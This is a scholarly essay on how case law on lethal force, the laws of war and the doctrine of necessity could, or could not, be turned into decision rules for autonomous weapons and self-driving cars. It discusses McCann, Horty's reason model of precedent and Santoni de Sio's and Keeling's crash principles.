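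### A car with an old aerial

Thirty years earlier, European judges had looked further back than two seconds. In March 1988 the British authorities expected three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. They sent soldiers from the SAS, a special forces unit, to help the local police arrest the suspects. At the briefing the soldiers were told that there would be a car bomb, that the suspects could probably set it off by pressing a button, and that they were likely to do so if challenged.

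On 6 March one of the suspects parked a white Renault near the site of the ceremony. A bomb-disposal adviser examined it from the outside for less than two minutes and noticed a rusty aerial on a fairly new car. He reported a "suspect car bomb", meaning that he could not rule one out, but the soldiers heard that there was a bomb. When they closed in, the suspects moved their hands suddenly, and the soldiers shot all three dead, hitting them 29 times. None of the three had a gun or a detonator, and the car held no bomb, though their explosives were later found in Spain.

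The relatives' complaint led to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state kill to protect others only when this is "absolutely necessary". The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed killing was necessary, and had good reasons to believe it given what their superiors had told them. They found that the soldiers' actions, taken alone, did not breach the Convention.

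In McCann and Others v United Kingdom (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the soldiers who shot dead three IRA suspects in Gibraltar had not themselves violated the right to life, but ruled by ten votes to nine that the operation as a whole had. The court found that the authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border, and had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. They had then passed on "working hypotheses" as certainties to soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had found no violation.

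The judges found that the soldiers' written instructions carefully reflected the legal standard. The soldiers could open fire only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was endangering life or about to, and if there was no other way to prevent it. So a correct rule can still lead to an unlawful killing if people apply it to bad information. One soldier testified that he had been 100 per cent sure there was a bomb. But suppose each of four assumptions was 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it: the car held a bomb, it was radio-controlled, the suspects had the transmitter with them, and they would use it if challenged. The chance that all four were true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

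### Why one camera frame is not enough

A police robot that computed a threat score from its current camera frame and fired above some threshold would apply the moment-of-threat rule that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Barnes*. It could wrongly hold fire or wrongly shoot. In *Plumhoff*, it would detect a car that had nearly stopped. In *Scott*, it would detect no threat to other vehicles or pedestrians, and the majority accepted that Harris posed none when he was rammed. In *Barnes*, it would detect that Officer Felix was in danger on the car's doorsill but miss the toll violation that had started the encounter.

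The rule has to use everything the machine has sensed so far, in sequence, together with facts that no sensor supplies, such as the reason for the stop. The machine can easily store all this, but it is harder to specify how the rule should use it, because the judges did not list which earlier events matter, and the same event may make a suspect look more or less dangerous.

Under *McCann*, the state's responsibility for a killing can also depend on decisions made by people other than the shooter. The machine could not tell from its own sensors whether police had passed up a safer arrest an hour earlier, or whether a confident report was based on a rusty aerial. Someone would have to check the plan before switching the machine on, and anyone sending it a report would have to include how uncertain the report was. The two courts also give a programmer different guidance. The European court held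 the authorities' earlier mistakes against the state, while the American court has yet to decide whether it matters that an officer created the danger.

### The treaty rules on attacks

The main rules on attacks in war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States and Israel, never ratified it, but many of its rules bind them as customary international law.

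Article 48 imposes the duty of distinction "at all times". Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may therefore be a lawful target while a tank column is approaching it and a civilian object again a few days later. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires that they be treated as one.

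Article 51 also contains the proportionality test, which compares expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so a commander can break the rule with an attack that happens to kill nobody. The treaty doesn't define a unit for military advantage or a ratio at which civilian harm becomes excessive.

Article 57, on precautions, reads more like a procedure. Those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, if circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian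 harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the attack has begun, so it is very hard to fulfil with a weapon that stops receiving new information after launch.

### Targeted killings

These rules work best when fighters wear uniforms, and the people Israel was fighting did not. Two human rights groups challenged Israel's policy of strikes on particular individuals in the West Bank and Gaza in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), a Supreme Court of Israel case. According to the groups, by the end of 2005 the strikes had killed close to 300 members of what Israel regarded as terrorist organisations and about 150 civilians who were nearby.

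The government argued that the militants were "unlawful combatants", a third category of people whom soldiers could attack at any time but who had none of a soldier's rights if captured. The judges found too little support for this category in existing law and classed the militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The legality of each strike therefore depended on what counts as taking a "direct" part and how long the loss of protection lasts.

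To decide whether someone takes a direct part in the fighting, the judges looked at what that person does for it. They counted anyone who gathers intelligence on the army, operates a weapon, drives fighters to the battle or plans an attack. They did not count people who only sell the fighters food or medicine, give them money or spread their propaganda. They did count a driver who brings ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, although other lawyers disagree. A van carrying ammunition may look the same from the air as one carrying food.

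A person who fought once and then gave it up regains full protection. A person who has made an armed group his "home" and commits one attack after another remains a lawful target between attacks, because he is preparing for the next one. The judges left the cases between these two examples to be assessed individually.

They then set four conditions for a strike on a civilian who has lost protection:

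1. The army must have thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he does, and it carries a heavy burden of proof.
2. It may not attack if a less harmful means is available. If soldiers can arrest the person, they should, unless an arrest would put their lives at too much risk or harm more bystanders than the strike.
3. Afterwards there must be an independent investigation into the strike and into whether the army identified the right person.
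4. The harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage.

The second condition brings the law of war closer to policing, since a soldier may normally kill an enemy soldier without trying to capture him first. The judges took it from Israeli domestic law and noted that it may be especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the ground. Courts elsewhere may not follow them. To illustrate the fourth condition, the judges said that soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch, even if they also hit a neighbour, but may not bomb the building from the air and hit scores of residents and passers-by. Strikes under the policy had killed about one bystander for every two targets, and the judges did not say whether this was too many. They concluded that such strikes are neither always lawful nor always unlawful. The military must examine each one in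 advance, and the Supreme Court of Israel can review the findings.

### Which parts a program could check

A program could test some elements of these rulings with sensors, maps and records, but others require a judgement that neither the courts nor the treaty defined in measurable terms.

| Test | A program could check | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| *Garner* | Is a weapon visible in the suspect's hand? Did a warning sound? | Do the facts amount to probable cause? Was a warning feasible? |
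| *Graham* | What offence did the dispatcher report? Is the suspect running? | How much does each factor weigh? What would a reasonable officer do? |
| *Scott* | How fast is the car going? How many people are near its path? | How likely is a crash? How much does the driver's fault count? |
| *Barnes* | What happened earlier, and when? | Which earlier events matter, and do they make the suspect look more dangerous or less? |
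| *McCann* | Does each report carry a source and a confidence level? | Did the planners take enough care to avoid killing? |
| Distinction | Is there a uniform or a tank? Is the site on a list of protected places? | Is this civilian taking a direct part? Does this object contribute to military action? |
| Proportionality | How many people are within the blast radius? | What is the military advantage worth? How much harm is excessive? |
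| Precautions | Would a smaller bomb destroy the target? Has the picture changed since launch? | What is feasible? |
| Targeted killings | Do separate sources agree on the person's identity? Are troops close enough to make an arrest? | Is the evidence good enough? How much risk must the soldiers accept? |

Even the checkable questions are harder to answer than they seem. Whether someone is holding a weapon is probably the easiest, but a phone can look like a pistol at night, and a person holding a kitchen knife may be cooking. Harris held no weapon but endangered others with his car.

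How easily a program can determine whether a less harmful means is available depends on the choice. If a planner has two bombs and the smaller one would destroy the target, a program can compare them. To consider an arrest, the program would have to predict how the suspect, the soldiers and the neighbours would behave. Someone would also have to decide how much danger to the soldiers is worth accepting to spare the suspect's life, and the Israeli judges said only that the risk must not be too great.

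Such checks are therefore more useful for stopping an attack than for approving one. If a smaller bomb would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians, software can reject the larger one without putting a value on the target. Otherwise, a person still has to judge whether the target is worth the civilian deaths that the larger bomb is likely to cause.

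## Drawing a general rule from a few decided cases

The judges who convicted Dudley and Stephens had to decide about one killing in one boat, and did not have to consider a boat with a hundred people in it or a runaway lorry on a busy street. A programmer who wants a car to follow their judgment has to consider such cases, because the car will do something in every situation it gets into, even if it only keeps going straight. Lawyers routinely extend old decisions to new facts, and since the 1980s researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to describe this process precisely enough for a computer.

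### Following and distinguishing a precedent

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court has to follow the earlier decisions of the courts above it, and usually its own as well. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, follows the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah in saying that this system matters most when judges disagree with the decisions they have to follow. But the US Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, as it did in 2022 when it ended the constitutional right to abortion. Foreign decisions aren't binding, so the English judges in the twins' case could borrow one idea from a Canadian judge and reject another. A precedent is also binding only on the points the court had to settle to decide the case. Later courts don't have to follow Lord Justice Brooke's remarks about a pilotless aircraft, because they weren't necessary for deciding about the twins.

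A court that dislikes the result a precedent would require can distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts and holding that the earlier ruling doesn't cover the new case. Any two cases differ in some way, so precedent would never bind judges if any difference were enough. The legal philosophers A. W. B. Simpson and Joseph Raz identified two limits. The later court may change the earlier rule only by adding a condition that narrows it, and the narrowed rule must still produce the same result in the cases that courts have already decided under the earlier one.

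Suppose *Dudley* stands for the rule that nobody may kill a person who threatens no one in order to save others. A later court could add the exception "unless a court approved the killing beforehand", since no court had approved Dudley's, but it could not add "unless the killing saves more lives than it takes", because Dudley would then have been acquitted.

### Cases as sets of factors

Researchers who model precedent usually describe a case by its factors, which are facts that always favour the same side. In trade secret disputes, for example, it helps the defendant if anyone could have discovered the secret by taking the product apart. For a killing in an emergency, "the victim threatened nobody" counts against the defendant, while "the victim was near death" and "the killing saved more lives" count in favour.

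The simplest way to use factors is a fortiori reasoning, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". Let *A* be the factors against a defendant who lost, and *F* the factors in that defendant's favour. A new defendant, with factors *A*′ and *F*′, must also lose whenever

*A* ⊆ *A*′ and *F*′ ⊆ *F*

In words, the new defendant has at least as much against them and no more in their favour. This test is hard to dispute, but it doesn't use the judges' explanation. Dudley killed someone who threatened nobody, and he chose the victim himself. Both facts go into *A*, so the precedent wouldn't cover a killer whose victim was the only person within reach, even if the judges would have thought that choice irrelevant.

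The American philosopher John Horty developed the reason model to make use of the explanation. Each case now has a set of factors, an outcome and a reason, which consists of the winning side's factors that the judges considered sufficient for the outcome. By deciding as they did, the judges ranked that reason above all the losing side's factors in the case. If *r* is the reason and *L* is the set of losing factors present, the decision establishes

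*U* < *V* for every *U* ⊆ *L* and every *V* ⊇ *r*

where *V* contains only factors that favour the winning side. Later courts may decide as they like, provided that they never reverse a ranking, so that *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* never both hold. A fortiori reasoning is the special case in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) explains.

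Horty proved in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that the reason model of precedent is equivalent to the familiar picture of judges narrowing rules within the limits that Raz and Simpson described, though the two look quite different. Horty prefers to think of courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons. This view is useful to programmers because a control program needs an order of priority, which legal texts often lack.

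### Two crashes and a yacht

The table codes *Dudley* and two invented crashes. In one, a car can avoid killing two people in the road only by mounting the pavement and killing a bystander. In the other, a car's brakes fail as three people cross a narrow street. It will kill all three if it goes straight, but only one of them if it steers left.

| Situation | In favour of lawfulness | Against | Result |
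|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | Victim near death, more lives saved | Victim no threat | Unlawful, as the judges decided |
| Pavement | More lives saved | Victim no threat | Must be unlawful |
| Narrow street | More lives saved, victim already in the car's path | Victim no threat | Open |

The judges in *Dudley* ranked {victim no threat} above {victim near death, more lives saved}, and therefore above each of those two factors alone. A court could allow the swerve onto the pavement only by ranking {more lives saved}, the one factor in its favour, above {victim no threat}, which would reverse the ranking in *Dudley*. So a car that follows the precedent must not swerve. The case against swerving is stronger than the case against Dudley, because the bystander, unlike Dudley's victim, wasn't dying.

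In the narrow street, a court could rule either way without reversing any earlier ranking of reasons. It could allow the car to steer left for the reason {more lives saved, victim already in the car's path}, because nobody has ranked that pair against {victim no threat}. It could also decide that steering left is unlawful. By the definitions in Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004), the law is determinate for the pavement, where only one outcome is legally acceptable, and indeterminate for the street, where every possible outcome is acceptable.

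*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses another part of Horty's work to put such rankings into software. Each reason becomes a default rule of the form *X* → *Y*, which holds unless a higher-priority rule defeats it. In the pavement case, the facts trigger two conflicting rules, "if swerving saves more lives, swerve" and "if the person there threatens nobody, do not swerve into them". The second has higher priority, so the car stays on the road. In the narrow street, the facts trigger conflicting rules that have not been ranked. Unlike a court, which can wait for such a case to arise, the programmer has to rank them before the car leaves the factory.

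### Three saved or a thousand

A factor is either present or absent, so "more lives saved" applies equally to a killing that saves three people and one that saves a thousand. As coded above, *Dudley* would forbid killing one person to save a whole city, a case the judges never considered.

Horty and others have therefore extended the model with dimensions, which are facts with a value on a scale that runs from favouring the defendant to favouring the prosecution. In the simplest version of this model, a precedent against a defendant covers only new cases that are at least as bad for the defendant on every scale. Dudley's killing saved three people, so the precedent covers a car that kills a bystander to save two, but not one that does so to save a thousand.

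If a court ever allowed someone to kill one person to save a thousand, the law would still be unsettled for saving any number from 4 to 999. Each ruling on a number in that range would narrow the gap, and ten would be enough to find the exact threshold if each happened to fall in the middle of the remaining gap. But English courts produced only two leading judgments on killing out of necessity between 1884 and 2000.

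Replacing factors with scales also unexpectedly reduced the reason model to a fortiori reasoning. A later court could always cite a small difference on some scale, such as four lives saved instead of three, as a new reason that no court had yet outweighed, so the judges' explanation again made no difference. Horty's *Modifying the reason model* proposes a repair, but no repair can supply the missing rulings.

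### Who picks the factors

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared precedent to a father taking off his hat in church and telling his son to watch how it's done. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart says the boy might wonder whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he does it, or whether the hat goes under the seat. The boy can usually guess, because he knows what sort of thing adults care about.

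A programmer coding *Dudley* has a similar problem with higher stakes. The table treats "already in the car's path" as a new factor. Another programmer might reason that a pedestrian in front of a car without brakes is near death, as Parker was. The factors in the narrow street would then be the same as those in *Dudley*, and the car would have to go straight on and kill all three pedestrians. Steering left would save two of them and make the third no worse off. The two programmers label the same fact differently, and the formal model provides no way to establish which label is right.

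Each factor in the model must also always favour the same side. Approval by a public authority helped the surgeons in the twins' case, but in the German airliner case the state's involvement was a large part of the judges' objection. A programmer could split approval into "by a court" and "by a legislature", but only someone who already understood the two judgments would know to do so.

The reason for a decision can be just as uncertain. The three appeal judges in the twins' case gave different reasons, and each reason would produce a different ranking. A cautious programmer could reason a fortiori and treat every fact in the surgeons' favour as necessary, but then the precedent would cover little except other conjoined twins.

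Some ways of coding the facts make precedents contradict each other. Suppose a programmer codes the passengers' weight in *Holmes* as a danger to the others in the boat. The victims in both *Holmes* and the twins' case would then count as endangering others, and they also seemed doomed and were owed a duty by whoever killed them. Yet the sailors' killing was unlawful and the surgeons' was lawful. The contradiction disappears if the operation was lawful partly because the court approved it.

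*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a similar example about trade secrets. The defendant loses one case but wins another on facts that were worse for the defense, so the two precedents require opposite outcomes in a third case. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) proposes a model that also records which court decided each case and when. This helps when a higher or later court has corrected an earlier one, but it doesn't help much with an American trial in 1842 and an English appeal in 2000, since neither court had authority over the other.

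### Too few cases, and unusual ones

The earlier table of emergency killings classified each case by five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the victim was a source of the danger and whether a public authority approved. Adding a sixth, whether the killing saves more lives than it takes, gives 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of answers. If the reason for the decision in *Dudley* was that the victim threatened nobody, the case covers the 16 combinations in which that is true and no authority approved. The twins' case, read narrowly, covers another 4. These two English judgments leave the other 44 combinations undecided, and every further question doubles the total number of combinations.

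Many different rules also fit the same two judgments. The rule could be that people may kill only someone who is a source of danger, only with a court's permission, only when they gain nothing themselves, or only in a hospital. Pi argues in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* that neither examples nor wording can ever determine a legal rule, so any regularity in what courts do must come from outside the law, for instance from economic pressures or social conditioning. This seems too strong, because the same argument would apply to a speed limit of 50 km/h, which drivers and courts apply every day. But it does raise a difficulty for programmers, because judges share a background that makes "only in a hospital" look silly, and software needs some substitute for that background.

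*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) suggests inductive logic programming as a method for learning from scarce examples. It searches for general logical rules that fit a set of decided cases, and it can work with fewer examples than statistical methods need. The paper applies the method to a customer-service chatbot, for which a company can write more examples whenever it wants them. That isn't possible for legal cases that arise from shipwrecks.

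Decided cases are also an unrepresentative sample of what happens. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, quotes the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote that litigated cases bear the same relation to ordinary disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". No court tried the corporal at Zeebrugge or the captain of the Australian warship, possibly because few people thought they deserved punishment. If so, the killings that people find easiest to accept are missing from the law reports, and a program that learned only from judgments would probably be stricter than the law is in practice.

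### Vehicles in the park

More cases would not cover every situation, because the words in a rule have open texture. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor.

Hart gave two reasons for this: rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever wrote the park rule had decided that quiet was worth more than the convenience of driving through, but had never compared quiet with the pleasure of a child in a toy car. Someone has to make that decision when the child arrives. Hart warned that lawyers who fix the meaning of every word beforehand settle such cases "in advance, but also in the dark". A programmer who defines "threat" or "vehicle" for a machine has to settle cases in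 much the same way.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) questioned even Hart's easy cases. He imagined a group of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's far from clear that the rule should keep it out. As Schauer explains, Fuller was rejecting the idea that the words alone can settle even the clear cases. He believed that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose.

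A weapon programmed to attack military trucks could make this mistake even with a perfect camera. It would correctly identify the memorial as a military truck and destroy an object that contributes nothing to anyone's war effort. The treaty rule on military objectives avoids the mistake because it requires an effective contribution to military action, which a camera cannot measure.

Some scholars think that open texture matters less than Hart supposed. Capps (2025) doubts the common view that the law "runs out" in a significant range of cases, and argues that whether it does depends on difficult questions about language and value that supporters of the view haven't resolved. A hard case may well have a correct answer that nobody has found yet. That would help a judge who has months to look for it, but a programmer would still need a method of finding it, and the nine Supreme Court justices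 who watched the same video of Victor Harris's car did not all agree.

Hart thought that killing was one of the subjects best suited to a fixed rule. Very few things matter more than a human life, he reasoned, so lawmakers can simply ban killing instead of requiring "due respect for human life". He thought the exceptions, such as self-defence, were few and fairly simple to identify. He was right about the ban, but the rulings on police shootings and conjoined twins show that the exceptions are much less simple than he thought. Autonomous weapons, and cars in unavoidable crashes, operate entirely within those exceptions.

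### Hindsight and mercy

Courts usually rule after the event, so people often have to guess what a standard such as "reasonable care" requires. A driver who guesses wrong usually does so once, but a carmaker programs its guess into a whole fleet, so several cars could repeat a mistake before a court rules on the first case.

Judgments also record only part of how the law treated the people involved. Dudley and Stephens served only six months for murder, and the American government remitted Holmes's penalty. A database of precedents would list both cases only as unlawful killings. A programmer could argue that six months for murder is close to forgiveness, so the software should treat such a killing as less than forbidden.

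The verdict is a better guide than the mercy that followed. Mercy towards the sailors made sense because, like a legal excuse, it took account of their hunger or terror, which a program doesn't feel. Officials can also condemn an act and still forgive the person who did it, but a programmer can only choose whether the program will do the act. Copying the verdict has a drawback, because officials can use mercy to soften a strict rule when it gives a terrible result. A car that follows the rule exactly will produce that result, and no official can soften it afterwards.

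### Law that computers already apply

Computers can still apply some laws. Millions of Americans prepare their tax returns with TurboTax, a program that contains a version of the income tax code. The user supplies the facts, the program works out the legal consequences, and the tax authority routinely accepts them. Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, uses this example against lawyers who consider legal reasoning too subtle for a machine. He argues that asking whether law in general is determinate makes little sense, because determinacy varies by context.

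Surden traces the variation to the choices officials have. They may be able to choose which law applies, what its words mean, or whether to make an exception, and each choice makes the outcome harder to predict. Explicit rules and narrow wording remove some choices, and officials can refrain from using those that remain. Tax software works partly because the authorities don't normally challenge people for relying on the published rules. At the other extreme, Surden cites a study in which legal experts correctly predicted 59 per cent of US Supreme Court decisions. A statistical model did better, at 75 per cent, but that success rate would be alarmingly low for a weapon.

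By this measure, most of the law on lethal force is very different from income tax law. The US Supreme Court explicitly kept its freedom to weigh the facts of each police shooting, and the Israeli judges required a separate assessment of every strike. Surden's argument does support automating some parts of the law. For example, checking whether a building is on a list of protected sites leaves officials almost no choice, so a computer can do it.

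His argument also implies that lawmakers could deliberately make an area of law more determinate. A legislature could enact a precise rule for unavoidable crashes, and the courts could decline to add exceptions. But Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, just as attempts to replace all standards with rules have failed. He accepts that a chatbot can issue a fishing licence, but thinks that more serious decisions need reasons, in ordinary language, from a person who is responsible for them. A precise crash rule could meet that demand if the legislators explained it, though it would still decide some cases they had not foreseen.

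### Letting the rules grow

Some researchers think machines could acquire rules case by case, as the common law did, instead of having them all written at the start. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) summarises a talk by Ilaria Canavotto, who is working with Horty and Eric Pacuit on applying the reason model to a robot childminder. Different people would decide particular cases as they came up, and the machine's norms would accumulate from those decisions.

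This is attractive for a robot childminder, for example, because parents could hardly write down everything they want in advance, but they can say that a child with a fever may skip homework. Under the reason model, that decision ranks the fever above the homework. The robot can apply the ranking next time and ask the parents about cases their earlier decisions leave open. If the parents later contradict an earlier answer, the software can detect this and ask which they meant. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, still described the project as work in progress.

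*Acting for the Right Reasons* proposes something similar for machines that learn by trial and error. A filter blocks any action that conflicts with the machine's ranked reasons, and a human judge corrects the ranking case by case when the machine makes a mistake. According to the Viennese research fund WWTF, the AXAIS project, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, aims to turn large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form machines can use, and to derive complicated norms from simple decisions.

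Language models offer another route. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) describes a method in which a person or a model retrieves similar past cases, selects the ones that apply and decides from those instead of from abstract guidelines. Nobody has to write a list of factors first, but the search and selection still involve choosing which features are relevant, and a lawyer may find that choice harder to inspect than a written list.

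Learning on the job is poorly suited to decisions about lethal force. A robot childminder can telephone the parents about homework, but a car with failed brakes has perhaps two seconds, and correcting its ranking afterwards doesn't help the person it hit. The decisions would have to come earlier, from simulations. A carmaker could show a panel thousands of invented crashes, record a decision and a reason for each, and have software reject any answer that reversed an earlier ranking. This would solve the shortage of cases and let the panel discover early that "near death" and "already in the path" need separate labels. But the panel's answers would not be precedents, so a court dealing with a real crash could ignore them all.

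## Rules for unavoidable crashes drawn from the law of necessity

A carmaker that wants rules a court will respect could start from past court decisions. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio took this approach in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017) for crashes in which a car cannot avoid a collision but can be programmed to control what or whom it hits.

Santoni de Sio turned to the law because other methods had not settled the question. Surveys suggest that many people would let a car kill one bystander to save several others, but plenty disagree, and so do philosophers. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, had recommended learning from lawyers, who deal with real cases and must decide them. Santoni de Sio therefore reconstructs the principles behind English and American necessity cases and asks which of them apply to a car. He is responding to the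 simple utilitarian argument that the car should kill one person rather than several because one death is a lesser evil. Courts also consider contracts, fault, rights and authority, and he examines each in turn.

### Nine tentative principles

| | Principle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A maker may, in some circumstances, program a car to kill. | *Re A*, where judges approved a planned killing |
| 2 | No program may systematically hit people whom the accident would not have involved but for the car's choice. | *Dudley and Stephens*, the right to life, incommensurability |
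| 3 | A program may target another vehicle only in very specific circumstances, which are unlikely to arise soon. | *Re A* |
| 4 | A car may damage property, including itself, to spare people, and the law could make this compulsory. | *Ruiz v Forman* |
| 5 | A driverless bus may not protect staff at its passengers' expense, and no maker may protect passengers at the expense of other road users. | *Holmes*, and the general duty not to injure strangers |
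| 6 | Industry custom and private contracts cannot settle the matter. | In criminal law, a victim's consent does not excuse a killing |
| 7 | A car may not hit a pedestrian or cyclist if it could hit a vehicle instead, even if that person was careless. | *Eagle v Chambers* |
| 8 | A car may not choose which vehicle to hit by how safe that vehicle is. | No case; all motorists accepted the same risk |
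| 9 | A public authority, preferably an elected one, should make these decisions. | *Re A*, where a court approved the operation first |

Santoni de Sio imagines a case in which the third principle could apply. Six vehicles are about to fall off a high bridge, and one of them, which has lost its driver and carries only a toddler, will push the others over. A driverless car could save everyone else by knocking that vehicle off first. A programmer who planned for this would be in much the same position as the twins' surgeons, so a court should arguably acquit her. Santoni de Sio admits that no car could sense and calculate all this.

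The sixth principle is a reply to the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who suggested that railway workers might reasonably agree in advance that someone may kill a few of them in an emergency to save more. George Christie asked why such an agreement should matter if nobody ever makes one. Santoni de Sio adds that the workers' consent would make no difference, because it isn't needed if the killing is lawful on other grounds and can't make an unlawful killing lawful. He allows one possible exception, a contract in which a car's user accepts that the car may sacrifice its passengers, but he doubts that anyone would sign it.

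The seventh principle comes from negligence law, under which courts divide the cost of an accident among those at fault. In *Goddard and Walker v Greenwood*, a pedestrian crossed against the lights, and the court held him 80 per cent responsible for his injuries. The driver still had to pay the rest, because a green light does not remove the duty to keep a lookout. In *Eagle v Chambers*, a driver hit someone who was walking dangerously along a dual carriageway. Lady Justice Hale still gave the driver the larger share of the blame, because cars are "potentially dangerous weapons". Criminal courts are stricter, and let a driver charged with a negligent killing rely on the victim's carelessness only if it was the sole cause of the death.

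Santoni de Sio concludes that a car must not aim at jaywalkers or at motorcyclists without helmets, and that better sensors may even increase what the law expects of a carmaker. The general point about drivers' duties is sound, but the two English cases only weakly support a rule about whom to hit, because they concerned who should pay after an accident and neither driver had to choose between two victims.

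He gives four reasons for the ninth principle. Private companies might abuse a power to decide who dies, or they might extend it from clear cases to doubtful ones. A public procedure can check predictions more reliably, and it may be the only fair way to settle a question that citizens disagree about. The authority could issue binding guidelines to manufacturers or run a central system that takes control of traffic in an emergency. He prefers a legislature to the courts because judges have no precedents for such crashes and might decide arbitrarily.

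### One crash with three options

Suppose a car with one passenger loses its brakes as two pedestrians cross the road ahead. It can go straight on, steer left into an empty parked car, or steer right onto the pavement, where a bystander is standing. The probabilities below are invented.

| Option | Person at risk | Chance of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Two pedestrians | 0.8 each | 1.6 |
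| Left, into the parked car | The passenger | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right, onto the pavement | The bystander | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this case, the fourth principle favours wrecking the parked car, the second rules out steering onto the pavement, and the fifth forbids the maker from sparing the passenger a small risk by having the car run over the pedestrians.

The second and seventh principles conflict if a man is asleep in the parked car, with a 0.3 chance of dying in a collision. The seventh requires the self-driving car to hit a vehicle rather than pedestrians. The second forbids it from hitting the sleeping man, who would have no part in the accident unless the car steered into him. The list does not rank one principle above the other.

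The problem is different if the vehicle would hit a concrete wall instead of the parked car, with a 0.9 chance of killing the passenger. Santoni de Sio thinks the duty to avoid pedestrians probably holds even when the only alternative is to kill the passenger, but he also thinks makers should not be allowed to program cars to sacrifice their customers. He proposes designing roads and vehicles so that the choice hardly ever arises. This is sensible advice for road planners, but it gives programmers no rule for the cases that remain.

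If the car can't steer left at all, the principles require it to go straight on, though this means 1.6 expected deaths instead of 0.5. They don't determine what the car should do if it is skidding towards three people on a crossing and can steer only enough to hit either one of them or the other two. All three are pedestrians already involved in the accident, and there is no property or vehicle to hit instead. The principles also contain no probabilities, so they don't settle whether the car may use the pavement if the bystander's chance of dying is 1 in 100.

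### Keeling's search for agreement

Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, likes the idea of starting from the law but objects that Santoni de Sio's answer fails to achieve its purpose. The law was supposed to help because people disagree about when harm is justified. It could help by showing which moral theory is right, or by leading people with different theories to the same rule for cars. Keeling argues that the nine principles do neither, because they are one more contested theory. In his view, a utilitarian has no reason to accept them, since they sometimes lead to more deaths and rest on rights and incommensurability, which utilitarians don't recognise.

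One could reply that people accept laws as compromises without agreeing on the reasons for them. Keeling answers that how a car should distribute harm is a moral question and needs a moral argument. That requirement seems too demanding for a legislature, which can set a speed limit without a shared theory of risk, but Keeling's objection is fair against anyone who hopes the law will end the philosophical dispute.

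His own proposal uses an idea from economics. Let *d*ᵢ(*a*) be person *i*'s chance of dying if the car does *a*. Option *a* is better than option *b* in the Pareto sense if

*d*ᵢ(*a*) ≤ *d*ᵢ(*b*) for everyone, and *d*ᵢ(*a*) < *d*ᵢ(*b*) for at least one person

An option is Pareto efficient if no other option is better than it in this sense. Under Keeling's principle, when a car must harm somebody and only one option is efficient, programming the car to take that option is justified, other things being equal. He states the principle for harms that are certain and thinks it could be adapted to uncertain ones. In his example, a driverless car comes round a blind bend and meets a speeding car. If the driverless car brakes, its passenger and the other driver both die. If it swerves off the road, only its passenger dies, so it should swerve.

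He finds the same pattern in the necessity cases. Separating the twins saved one girl, and the other would soon have died anyway. In Dudley's boat, the men could have killed any one of the four to feed the rest, so there were several efficient outcomes rather than one. He also thinks that rival moral theories can all accept the principle. Utilitarians can accept it because the chosen option always has the best total outcome. Followers of T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule, can accept it because it leaves nobody worse off. People who believe in strict duties not to kill can accept it because the victim would have died anyway and nobody has to compare the worth of two lives.

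The trade-off for this agreement is that the principle rarely applies. In the three-option crash, each choice endangers different people, so all three are efficient and the principle gives no way to choose among them, even though hitting the parked car is obviously best. It would also give no answer on the blind bend if swerving raised the passenger's chance of dying from 0.90 to 0.91.

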